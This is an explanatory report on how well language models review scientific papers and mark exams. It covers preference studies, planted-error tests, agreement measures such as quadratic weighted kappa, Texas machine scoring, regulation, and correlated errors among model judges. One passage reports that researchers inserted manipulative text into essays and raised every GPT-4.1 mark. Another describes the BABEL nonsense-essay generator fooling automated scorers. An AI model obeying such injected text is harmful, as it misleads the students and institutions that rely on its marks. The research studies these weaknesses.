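The main judge was another model, GPT-5.5, which compared each pair of reviews in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won 132 comparisons and the human review won none. In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order. Three former journal editors, who didn't know where the reviews came from, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

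GPT-5.5's 132-to-0 result shows a very consistent preference, but a judge that always favoured the longer review could be just as consistent. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Length and style therefore can't account for much of the result. GPT-5.5 also reached nearly the same verdicts when it had the full manuscript, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

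An AI judge may rate the content of AI reviews more generously than a specialist would. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, in which a model rates the criticisms. Its ratings agreed with the scientists' about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Yet on a set of nearly the same number of papers, it passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, compared with 60.0% in the original study. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figure rose only from 50.2% to 53.4%. An AI judge can apparently agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still greatly overrate one model.

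The editors are a useful but limited check on GPT-5.5. They hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a criticism sounded important and constructive but often not whether it was true. Dolan's account suggests that all three judged the same ten pairs, which would make the 30 judgements weaker evidence than 30 separate comparisons. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports objections that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, that the sample contained little qualitative research, and that an LLM invented the criteria. Dolan, however, says the criteria were seven areas taken from rapidPeer, and that the AI judge decided only which of them applied to each paper.

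King and Worthington also had the reviews' claims checked against the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes, 57 of 1,039 assessments were incorrect for the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). In the study of Nature papers, the models made more mistakes than the top-rated humans. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the three models in that study, which may explain some of the reversal. The two studies also defined mistakes differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. That definition would include the complaint about the missing climate correction, but probably not a misunderstanding of what particle physicists normally publish.

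Their results are good evidence that a leading model can now give authors feedback that readers prefer to very good human feedback. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or what would happen if research as a whole switched to AI reviewing. They disclosed that they had created and run rapidPeer, though its human reviewers did worse than the model in this comparison.

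Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok were much less favourable. They compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. They concluded that AI could screen for basic errors but lacked insight and critical judgement. Differences in models and instructions could explain much of the conflict with King and Worthington, and so could the way the reviews were measured. A reader comparing two reviews of one paper may prefer the clearer and more thorough one without noticing that the same model makes similar points about every paper.

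### Scores and planted errors

The evidence on scores is less favourable to AI, though much of it comes from weaker models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, score 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. When the models read only the text, their averages for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2.

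Alharbi found that the models' scores correlated only weakly with the human averages, even though the sample made a strong correlation easier to achieve by including many papers that human reviewers had clearly liked or disliked. Adjusting the scale therefore wouldn't help much. A conference could raise its cut-off if high scores were the only problem, and it could use even a narrow range of scores if good papers reliably got 7.2 and poor ones 7.0.

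Alharbi then gave Qwen the manuscript and a pair of AI reviews and had it act as an editor. Its decisions matched the conference's for 60.6% of the pairs, exactly the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6. That rule would accept nearly every paper, because even clear rejections had average AI scores of about 7.

Social scientists made a similar comparison in *Just Ask the Model*, using reviews from the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The models missed some of the experts' criticisms, raised generic issues and gave ratings that bunched towards the middle. The paper warns that narrow ranges and "halo effects" distort measures of agreement. A halo effect occurs when a good general impression of a paper raises its ratings on every criterion.

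A model that scores papers within a narrow range can rank them as experts do and still give very different scores. Suppose experts rate three papers 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and a model rates them 65, 68 and 71. The model's ratings correlate perfectly with the experts' ratings, but its average error is 14 points, slightly more than if it had given every paper 60. Studies that report only one measure of agreement can therefore make an AI reviewer look better or worse than it is.

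Planting errors in papers avoids the need to treat human scores as the standard. Alharbi made 145 changes to 55 of the ICLR papers and checked that each change was detectable. One changed a "2.25× speed-up" in a paper's summary to "2.5×" while the results still gave 2.25. Others reversed a conclusion or contradicted a figure. Each change comes with an answer key, so a review can be scored on whether it identifies the error.

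Under the ordinary instructions, the models found 12.1% of the errors, and neither model noticed any of the reversed trends. When also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures, they found 22.2% of the errors. When shown the figures, the models gave the papers higher scores but were worse at finding errors. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models hadn't seen.

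This is good evidence that these two models didn't check papers carefully, but it doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better. Nobody gave human reviewers the altered papers, and many people would miss a changed number in an abstract. It doesn't show how well the newest models check papers either, since both of these are considerably weaker. The AAAI team also planted errors in published papers. Its system of separate stages and tools caught significantly more of them than the same kind of model with a simple prompt, so the way an institution sets up a model can matter a great deal.

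Alharbi's models did well on a test of institutional bias that many human reviewers might fail. Adding the names of famous or obscure institutions to a paper had almost no effect on its scores or on how many errors the models found. The models may have ignored reputation, but they also gave nearly every paper a 7, which left little room for favouritism to show in the scores.

### Do better comments lead to better verdicts?

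Few studies have measured comments and verdicts on the same papers. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI as a peer reviewer*, using 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them. They collected the 77 original human reviews and generated 41 more with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in a common format to hide their origin, and two editors then scored them on seven aspects of quality.

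The editors gave the AI reviews an average score of 13.2 out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human reviews. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews scored higher on five of the seven aspects, including precision and suggestions for improvement. But the AI recommendations matched the journal's decisions for 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers and about 50% expected by chance.

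The researchers conclude that AI reviews are "non-inferior" to human ones at matching the journal editors' decisions, but the study is too small to support this. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI doing 26 percentage points worse to doing 17 points better. The human reviewers also had an advantage, because the editors read their reviews before deciding and never saw the AI ones. Given this, it is fairly impressive that the AI matched nearly as many decisions.

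Still, neither percentage measures accuracy, because a journal's decision reflects its own priorities, and all of the rejected manuscripts were eventually published. The AI recommendations also agreed with individual human reviewers more often than those reviewers agreed with each other, but a model that had learned only the average opinion would do the same.

The models in this study recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews, compared with 36% for the human reviewers, and never recommended acceptance or minor revision. AI reviewers therefore do not all give the generous scores that Alharbi found, and their leniency may depend heavily on the model and its instructions.

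Better comments might not produce better verdicts, because a verdict also requires the reviewer to weigh a paper's faults against the importance of its idea. Suppose a reviewer finds five real faults in a paper with an important idea, explains each one clearly and recommends rejection. All five comments could help the author, even if the paper deserves to be published despite its faults. An author can ignore a comment that overstates a minor problem, but the same misjudgement in a verdict could get the paper rejected. This is a particular concern with AI reviewers, because both the AAAI survey and the scientists who rated the Nature reviews found that they overstate minor problems, among other faults.

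Comments can still improve a decision if they point out a serious error. At AAAI, 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Biswas and colleagues couldn't tell from the survey whether the changes were improvements. That would be easier to check for changes based on a mistake in a proof or a faulty experiment than for those based on a paper's importance.

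King and Worthington's study can't settle the question, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The reviewers were trying to help authors, and the judges compared them on how well they did so. Turner thinks the results show that AI can do more of that work than he had previously argued, but he would have a person decide what a field should read.

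Even the benefit to authors needs a more direct test. Researchers could randomly give some authors human reviews and others AI reviews, then ask experts to compare the revised papers without knowing which kind of review each had received. The researchers could count the errors each group corrected, but they would still need the experts to judge which papers had improved.

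## What happens when exam marking is automated?

Testing organisations began automating their marking decades before conferences tried AI reviewers. In 1966 Ellis Page, an American education researcher, described Project Essay Grade, a program that scored school essays using features a computer of the time could count, such as commas, words and average word length. Page used these counts as proxies for qualities like fluency, and reported that the program's scores matched individual teachers' scores about as closely as the teachers' scores matched each other.

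In 1999 the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, began using a program called e-rater alongside human examiners in a business school admissions test. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation offered $100,000 in prizes for an essay-scoring contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Researchers still use the contest's essays to test new systems, including LLMs that can mark an essay from written instructions alone.

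### How an essay-scoring program works

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tried both the traditional method and LLMs on 1,545 essays from trial runs of Estonia's national exams. The traditional method works as follows:

1. People mark a sample of essays. In Estonia, two examiners gave each essay 0 to 3 points on each of nine criteria.
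2. Software turns each essay into numbers. Karjus and colleagues measured 108 features, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the number of corrections that a spelling and grammar checker made.
3. A statistical procedure finds the formula that best reproduces the human marks from those numbers.
4. The developers try the formula on essays that they didn't use to fit it, and compare its agreement with an examiner to a second examiner's.

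For an essay marked out of 15, the result might be a formula like this (the numbers are invented):

$$\text{mark} = 4 + \frac{\text{words}}{100} + 20 \times \text{share of rare words} - \frac{\text{errors per 100 words}}{2}$$

A 400-word essay with 10% rare words and four errors per 100 words would score 8 (4 + 4 + 2 − 2).

An LLM can mark essays without the formula. Karjus and colleagues gave each model the essay and one marking criterion at a time, and told it to explain its reasoning before giving a mark. On language criteria such as punctuation and vocabulary, the traditional program did about as well as the LLMs or better. It had a small advantage because only it could give fractions of a point.

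### Quadratic weighted kappa

The kappa used earlier for conference decisions treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense for marks, where 14 is much closer to 15 than to 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the measure that ranked the entries in the Kaggle contest, squares the differences:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two sets of marks}}{\text{average squared difference if the marks were paired at random}}$$

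Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of marks, is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-mark difference counts 16 times as much as a one-mark difference.

Suppose two examiners and a program mark four essays out of 10:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
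| First examiner | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Second examiner | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Program | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The squared differences between the two examiners' marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Pairing each of the first examiner's marks with every mark of the second's gives an average squared difference of 8.5, so the QWK is 1 − 0.5/8.5, or 0.94. For the program and the first examiner, the corresponding averages are 2.5 and 5.5, and the QWK is 0.55.

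Yet the ordinary correlation with the first examiner is about 0.95 for both. The program puts the essays in almost the right order but bunches its marks in the middle. A low QWK can therefore mean that a program ranks essays badly, bunches its marks, or is too harsh or generous throughout.

### Agreement based on length and vocabulary

A program can agree with an examiner more closely than a second examiner does without taking any account of what an essay argues. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between two people marking the same university exam answers. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and that better students tend to write longer essays with a richer vocabulary. A score based only on length and vocabulary might then have a correlation of 0.8 with the average mark of a large number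 of examiners. By the reasoning behind the agreement ceiling, its correlation with a single examiner would be

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.57$$

This is higher than the second examiner's 0.5, because the program's score contains none of the second examiner's personal opinions.

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built a program to expose this weakness. The BABEL generator takes a few keywords and produces a grammatical, long-winded essay that means nothing. Under the invented formula above, a BABEL essay of 500 words with 25% rare words and no errors would get 14 out of 15. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman describes trying the program's output on various scoring systems. Most of them gave it high marks, according to *ChatGPT vs. BABEL* on the education blog Curmudgucation.

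Defenders of automated scoring can reply that no real candidate writes like this, and that length and vocabulary are reasonable signs of quality in essays written in good faith. ETS also responded with a filter, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). But students have an incentive to learn what raises their marks, and a filter for complete nonsense won't catch a student who pads a weak argument with long words.

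There is little published evidence on how the newest LLMs mark BABEL essays. They probably no longer give these essays high marks, since they can usually tell when an essay has no argument. But they can be fooled in other ways. Karjus and colleagues inserted text into 100 essays to manipulate the model marking them, GPT-4.1. Every essay's mark rose, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. The researchers had given the model no protection against such text, and they expect that a human checker would notice it.

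LLMs also seem to respond to surface features of writing more than people do. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of undergraduate assignments, including word count. These features and the student's university together explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks, compared with 32% to 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks. Some of the gap exists because human marks contain more personal opinion, which no feature of the text could predict. But even if personal opinion accounted for half the variation in human marks, these factors would explain only about 22% of the rest.

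One group of features, covering sentence complexity and readability, clearly affected the models' marks but had no detectable effect on the human marks. This difference is uncertain, because the estimate for human marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect nearly as large. The models also did more than count words. A formula that explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks would have a correlation of 0.33 with them, whereas the three models' marks at Cambridge had correlations of between 0.58 and 0.67.

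### Language models as examiners

The most favourable results are in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026). The three researchers work for Medly AI, an education company, and used 32,534 answers to its mock GCSE exams. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The language models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction.

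Corsi and colleagues used 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had marked for students' degrees. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the remaining 608.

| Work marked | Number | QWK between best AI marks and human marks | QWK between two examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE English, mock exams | 899 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
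| GCSE maths, mock exams | 6,013 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE sciences, mock exams | 25,622 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Psychology, Cambridge | 106 | 0.62 | Not measured |
| Psychology, Nottingham | 138 | 0.42 | Not measured |
| Psychology, Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.35 | Not measured |

Fox and colleagues conclude that LLMs already work as a reliable second marker. The models' lead over the examiners is largest in English, where examiners disagree more and a program gains more by leaving out personal opinion. A program that predicted the average examiner perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.81 with each English examiner and 0.92 with each maths examiner, so the models had more room to overtake the examiners in English. Their larger lead there doesn't mean that they mark English better than maths, and the English result comes from only eight questions.

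The university results are much worse. At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the models often ranked the assignments differently from the staff, and the correlations between the two rankings were only 0.34 to 0.46. The models also bunched their marks, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Adjusting for differences in the overall distribution of marks raises the QWK in the table only from 0.42 to 0.49 at Nottingham and from 0.35 to 0.42 at Manchester Metropolitan. Across all three universities, the two problems together meant that when staff gave one assignment ten marks more than another, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the models' marks were 11.6 too high for work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 too low for work that had earned a First (70 or above).

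Any second marker would produce some shrinkage of this kind, because some of the lowest marks were too harsh by chance and some of the highest were too generous. If a human second marker's marks had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.7 with the official marks, a ten-mark difference would shrink to between five and seven marks, but the models shrank it far more.

Better instructions didn't solve these problems. Giving the models a university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini noticeably less accurate. Telling them to avoid bunching didn't help either. Corsi and colleagues also tried stretching the marks afterwards. For Claude, this raised the QWK from 0.39 to 0.49, but it also enlarged the errors, so the average error rose slightly, from 7.4 marks to 7.6. A university choosing between the two versions by QWK alone would have picked the less accurate one.

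The two studies may disagree partly because a GCSE mark scheme gives much more detail about how to earn each mark than a university's general criteria do. The mock exams also covered the full range of ability, while most of the university marks were in the 50s, 60s and 70s, and QWK tends to be lower when the work varies less. Neither study used definitive marks set by an exam board's senior examiners, so we can't calculate how often these models would give a candidate the definitive grade.

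In Estonia, the best model's total differed from the mean of the two examiners' totals by an average of 2.7 points out of 27 for 15-year-olds, and 3.4 points for school leavers. Comparing these differences with the examiners' own distances from the mean is biased against the models, because each examiner's mark is part of the mean. A third examiner of the same standard would be about 1.7 times as far from it as the original two. Depending on the model, between 46% and 68% of totals for the younger pupils were within the range of the human scores, and between 36% and 55% for the older ones. These results contradict Karjus and colleagues' conclusion that the models always stayed within that range.

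GPT-4.1 gave the school leavers 4.7 points more than the examiners did, and stricter instructions reduced the gap only to 4.3. Such differences are common. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 LLMs as markers of 2,377 essays from public collections. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart on average, even though all 12 correlated similarly with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing a model with another version changed the severity of the marking every time, by up to 133 points.

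A board can correct for a harsh marker quite easily if the harshness is constant. In the university study, adding 3.9 marks to everything Claude marked reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. But the board would need new human marks to recalculate the correction whenever the supplier changed the model.

### Closed questions and extended writing

A mock maths question asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The mark scheme gives one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. The main difficulty for a machine is reading the handwriting. A mock English question asks for a story about an unexpected visitor, with 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. Examiners choose the description that best fits the work. Even if a model reads every word correctly, it still has to assess how imaginative the story is.

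Short written answers are in between. Williamson (2026) explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that a marker has to recognise when different sentences mean the same thing, and that the hardest questions to mark have many acceptable answers that nobody can predict. Essay-scoring research, by contrast, has mostly used pieces of about 300 words and scored the quality of the writing rather than the content, so good results on such essays don't tell us much about how well a program would mark a history exam.

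The marking of closed questions can also go wrong, but the mistakes are easier to correct. According to The Texas Tribune, a 2026 review in Texas changed the scores for some answers consisting of a number, word or phrase, which raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts. Once experts decide that an unexpected phrase is correct, everyone who wrote it can get the mark, whereas a decision about one essay rarely settles how to mark another.

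### Differences between groups of students

A system can be accurate on average and still mark one group of students too low. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), by researchers at the University of Georgia and ETS, found that automated systems tend to give students who are learning English lower scores than they deserve for what they know. The training data contain few high-scoring answers from these students, so the systems learn to associate good answers with the way other students write. Adding artificial examples of high-scoring answers from English learners made the scores fairer by about as much as adding real ones did.

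*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no overall bias by gender or task in the scoring of French language tests. The studies of GCSE answers and psychology assignments didn't compare groups of students.

Most tests for bias compare the gap between machine and human marks across groups, which treats the human marks as the standard. If examiners mark down essays with unusual phrasing and the program learns to do the same, the gap will be zero for every group. To detect this bias, researchers could give examiners two versions of an answer with the same content, one rewritten in the style of an English learner.

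### Rules in England and the European Union

Ofqual told exam boards in England in September 2023 that they may not let an AI system decide a mark on its own (Ofqual, 2024). It explains that the rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the relevant definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual doesn't count a computer that applies fixed rules written by experts as AI, so boards can still mark multiple-choice papers automatically.

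Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. Boards can use AI to check human marking, which Williamson considers promising. According to the working paper, agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that AI marks are valid, and each qualification needs separate evidence. The results from the three universities support this, since the same models with the same instructions did far better at one than at another.

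The EU's AI Act treats evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use, so suppliers of marking systems must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council agreed in May to postpone these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Karjus and colleagues take the Act to mean that fully automated marking of important exams, without meaningful human control, is unacceptable. Boards still have a lot of freedom, because the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system and override its output but doesn't require anyone to read every script.

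### Machine scoring in Texas

Texas has used automated scoring in its state school tests since December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state's education agency developed its program from 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds. The agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary human scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

The program scores written answers first, and people then score at least 25% of them. The Texas Education Agency uses the human scores to monitor the program. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide to the system, says that unusual answers go to a person, whose score becomes the official one.

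Families and school districts can also pay $50 to have a person rescore a test. They get the money back if the score rises, and the score can't fall. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), scores rose on 35% of the 5,420 tests that Dallas submitted that year. Across the state, scores had changed on about 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted.

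These figures don't show that the program was too harsh. Scores can't fall when a person re-marks a test. If the person's score differed from the program's on 60% of tests, and was equally likely to be higher or lower, 30% of scores would rise and the other 30% would stay the same. Districts also tend to submit tests that look likely to improve. Appeals can often raise scores given by people too. In Estonia, where two people mark each school-leaving essay, appeals raised the score in 51% of 69 cases in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024.

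The results for eight- and nine-year-olds in Dallas are harder to explain this way. About 85% of roughly 450 test scores rose on rescoring, nearly 40% of them by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Even allowing for how the district chose the tests, differences that large suggest a fault in the original scoring or the rescoring.

### What an appeal can test

A group of Texas school districts sued the state, partly over automated scoring, and lost in the Fifteenth Court of Appeals (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, 2025). The News-Journal quotes the chief justice as saying that rescoring can show whether the program and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is a fair description of small differences in essay marks. If any mark from 11 to 14 out of 20 is defensible, a program that gives 12 and a person who gives 13 may both have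 marked the essay properly.

Even when an essay has no single correct mark, an appeal can still identify some marking errors. If the program gave an essay 6, and several examiners independently gave it between 11 and 14, the 6 is outside the defensible range and very probably a mistake. An appeal can also establish whether the program received the whole script and used the right mark scheme.

The reasons given for a mark are harder for a candidate to use. The candidate may be able to show that a stated reason is false, but an LLM's explanation may not describe what produced the mark, and Williamson warns that technical methods for explaining AI marks can also mislead. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them. A candidate could use this right to learn what part the system played in the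 decision, but not what mark the essay deserved.

Running the same program again is a poor way to handle an appeal, because a consistent program will usually repeat its mistakes. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times each, the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of the assignments, depending on the model.

A useful way to check a marking program is to run it on altered copies of an essay. A reviewer could replace rare words with common ones, or correct the spelling where the mark scheme gives no credit for it, and see whether the mark changes. A large change would show that something irrelevant had affected the mark. This test doesn't work properly with an examiner who remembers the original essay.

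The board also has to decide how to treat small differences between marks. In England, a reviewer should change a mark only to correct an error, so a defensible mark stands. In Texas, the higher score replaces the lower one, so an appeal can't lower a student's score. If the differences between the person's and the program's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two marks, an appeal raises the score by about 0.8 marks on average. Only students whose families or districts will risk the fee can appeal. A Dallas head teacher, most of whose pupils come from low-income families, told the newspaper that their parents were unlikely to put up $50.

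## What changes when one model replaces many human judges?

One argument for replacing human reviewers is that they are inconsistent. At NeurIPS, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, so a paper's acceptance may depend only on who read it. If one model read every paper under the same instructions, nobody would lose out by drawing an unusually harsh reviewer or a rival. Treating like cases alike would be a benefit even when nobody can prove the verdicts correct. King and Worthington list other complaints about human review, including weak incentives, long delays, missed errors and resistance to unorthodox findings.

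Using a single judge removes only some of what makes judges differ. The judge's general harshness affects every paper equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. The judge's particular likes and dislikes still affect every score, but they no longer show up as disagreement because there is no other judge to compare with.

Suppose a conference replaced three reviewers with one judge that always gave the same paper the same score, and whose scores depended on its own tastes as much as a typical reviewer's do. Cortes and Lawrence's estimates from the 2014 NeurIPS scores imply that the judge's scores would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the average opinion of all reviewers, compared with 0.87 for the average of three people. Rerunning the conference would produce the same decisions, but they would reflect the field's opinion less well. A model that has learned from many people's writing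 may be less influenced by individual tastes than any one of them, and would then do better than this.

### Does a model repeat its own verdict?

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same paper and instructions can produce different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland generated nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, repeating each evaluation ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%.

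Voss considers this a failure at the most basic part of a reviewer's job, but requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores to only about 57% of papers. Even if GPT-6-Sol was equally likely to give either of two neighbouring scores to each paper where its ten scores were not all the same, two runs would match on about 78% of all papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

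A one-point change in a rating still matters if it moves a paper across the line for acceptance. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested this with papers submitted to ICLR 2027, counting a 3 or 4 on the conference's 4-point scale as a vote to accept. When four models rated a sample of 24 papers a second time, the verdict changed on one paper (4%) for each of two Claude models, and on three (12.5%) and five (21%) for two Gemini models. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of papers, so the best models look considerably more consistent, although 24 papers can give only a rough estimate.

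Some of this consistency comes from the models using very little of the scale. The twenty models Guo tested gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. A judge can easily repeat a score that it gives nearly every paper, but such a score does little to show which papers are better. The models distinguished between papers more clearly when they had to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, so a conference would do better to use those percentiles than the ratings.

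The bigger difficulty is that suppliers keep replacing the model, which can change the standard it applies. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate on 183 randomly chosen submissions was 52 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's. The rate fell by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 submissions. Telling the two Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap.

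Much of the change came from the criticisms themselves. After another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, Opus 5.5's criticisms listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. In a check of 30 papers, the text supported 83% of the weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed and 87% of those Opus 4.6 listed. Opus 5.5's longer lists of mostly genuine faults made acceptance much less likely.

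A conference could avoid part of this problem by accepting the top 30% of papers instead of everything above a fixed score. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the papers accepted under one version would also be accepted under the other. For two runs of the same version, with correlations of around 0.9, the overlap would be about four-fifths. Both overlaps are higher than the NeurIPS committees', but authors rejected because of a software update would have much the same complaint as authors rejected because of which reviewers they were assigned.

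The judgement also depends on which model is chosen. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four LLMs review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. Depending on the model, the share recommended for major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Some of these recommendations may be reasonable, since a published article can still have faults, but the recommendation an author receives shouldn't depend so heavily on which model the editor chose.

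Averaging repeated runs removes some of the randomness in a model's scores. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, score 11,513 ICLR submissions three times from their titles and abstracts. The intraclass correlation was 0.417 for one run, which implies 0.68 for the average of three. But averaging can't correct errors that the runs share, such as this model's tendency to score papers too generously, so a conference needs judges who make different mistakes.

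### The effective number of judges

Suppose $n$ judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $r$. An error here is a departure from whatever reference the researchers have chosen, such as an answer key or the average human score. If each judge's errors have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

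The average of $m$ independent judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the errors of eight judges have a correlation of 0.3, the eight are worth only 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent judges. Adding more such judges hardly helps, because a hundred would be worth about 3.3, which is already close to the limit of 1/0.3 for any number of them.

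*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine LLM judges on 1,000 items with recorded answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Automated judges can also appear to share errors because the answer key is doubtful. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that each of three LLMs repeated 80 or 81 of 84 errors made by one automated judge. But 72 of those errors were on items with several human raters, and the raters had been unanimous on only 10 of them. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may therefore have been defensible.

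Peer review has no answer key, so *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) used recorded human judgements as the reference. The study covers 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and up to eight LLMs from different families. It follows the papers through independent review, the authors' replies, discussion among reviewers and the area chair's decision.

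Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other people's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. If each model were as accurate as one person and people's errors were independent, a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 among the models' errors would give this result under the formula. Mueller found that the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

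A panel worth nearly three human reviewers is still useful because many conference papers get only three or four human reviews, particularly when an AI review can cost less than a dollar. But the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, even after the researchers pooled all eight reviews. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms far more than people do.

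Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) points out that the count of missed weaknesses does not credit the models for problems that only they raised. The study also does not show whether the models were wrong where they all differed from the human reviewers. If all eight noticed a flaw that the reviewers had overlooked, the lower scores they gave would count as correlated error.

According to Newsroom America, after the models on the panel read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Discussion therefore didn't make the panel more independent. It had much the same effect on people in the simulated NIH panels.

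The researchers also had nine AI systems make the final decision on each paper. When the systems read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of that gap was to be expected, because the conference had based its decisions on the same human reviews.

Mueller tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

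### Similar reviews of different papers

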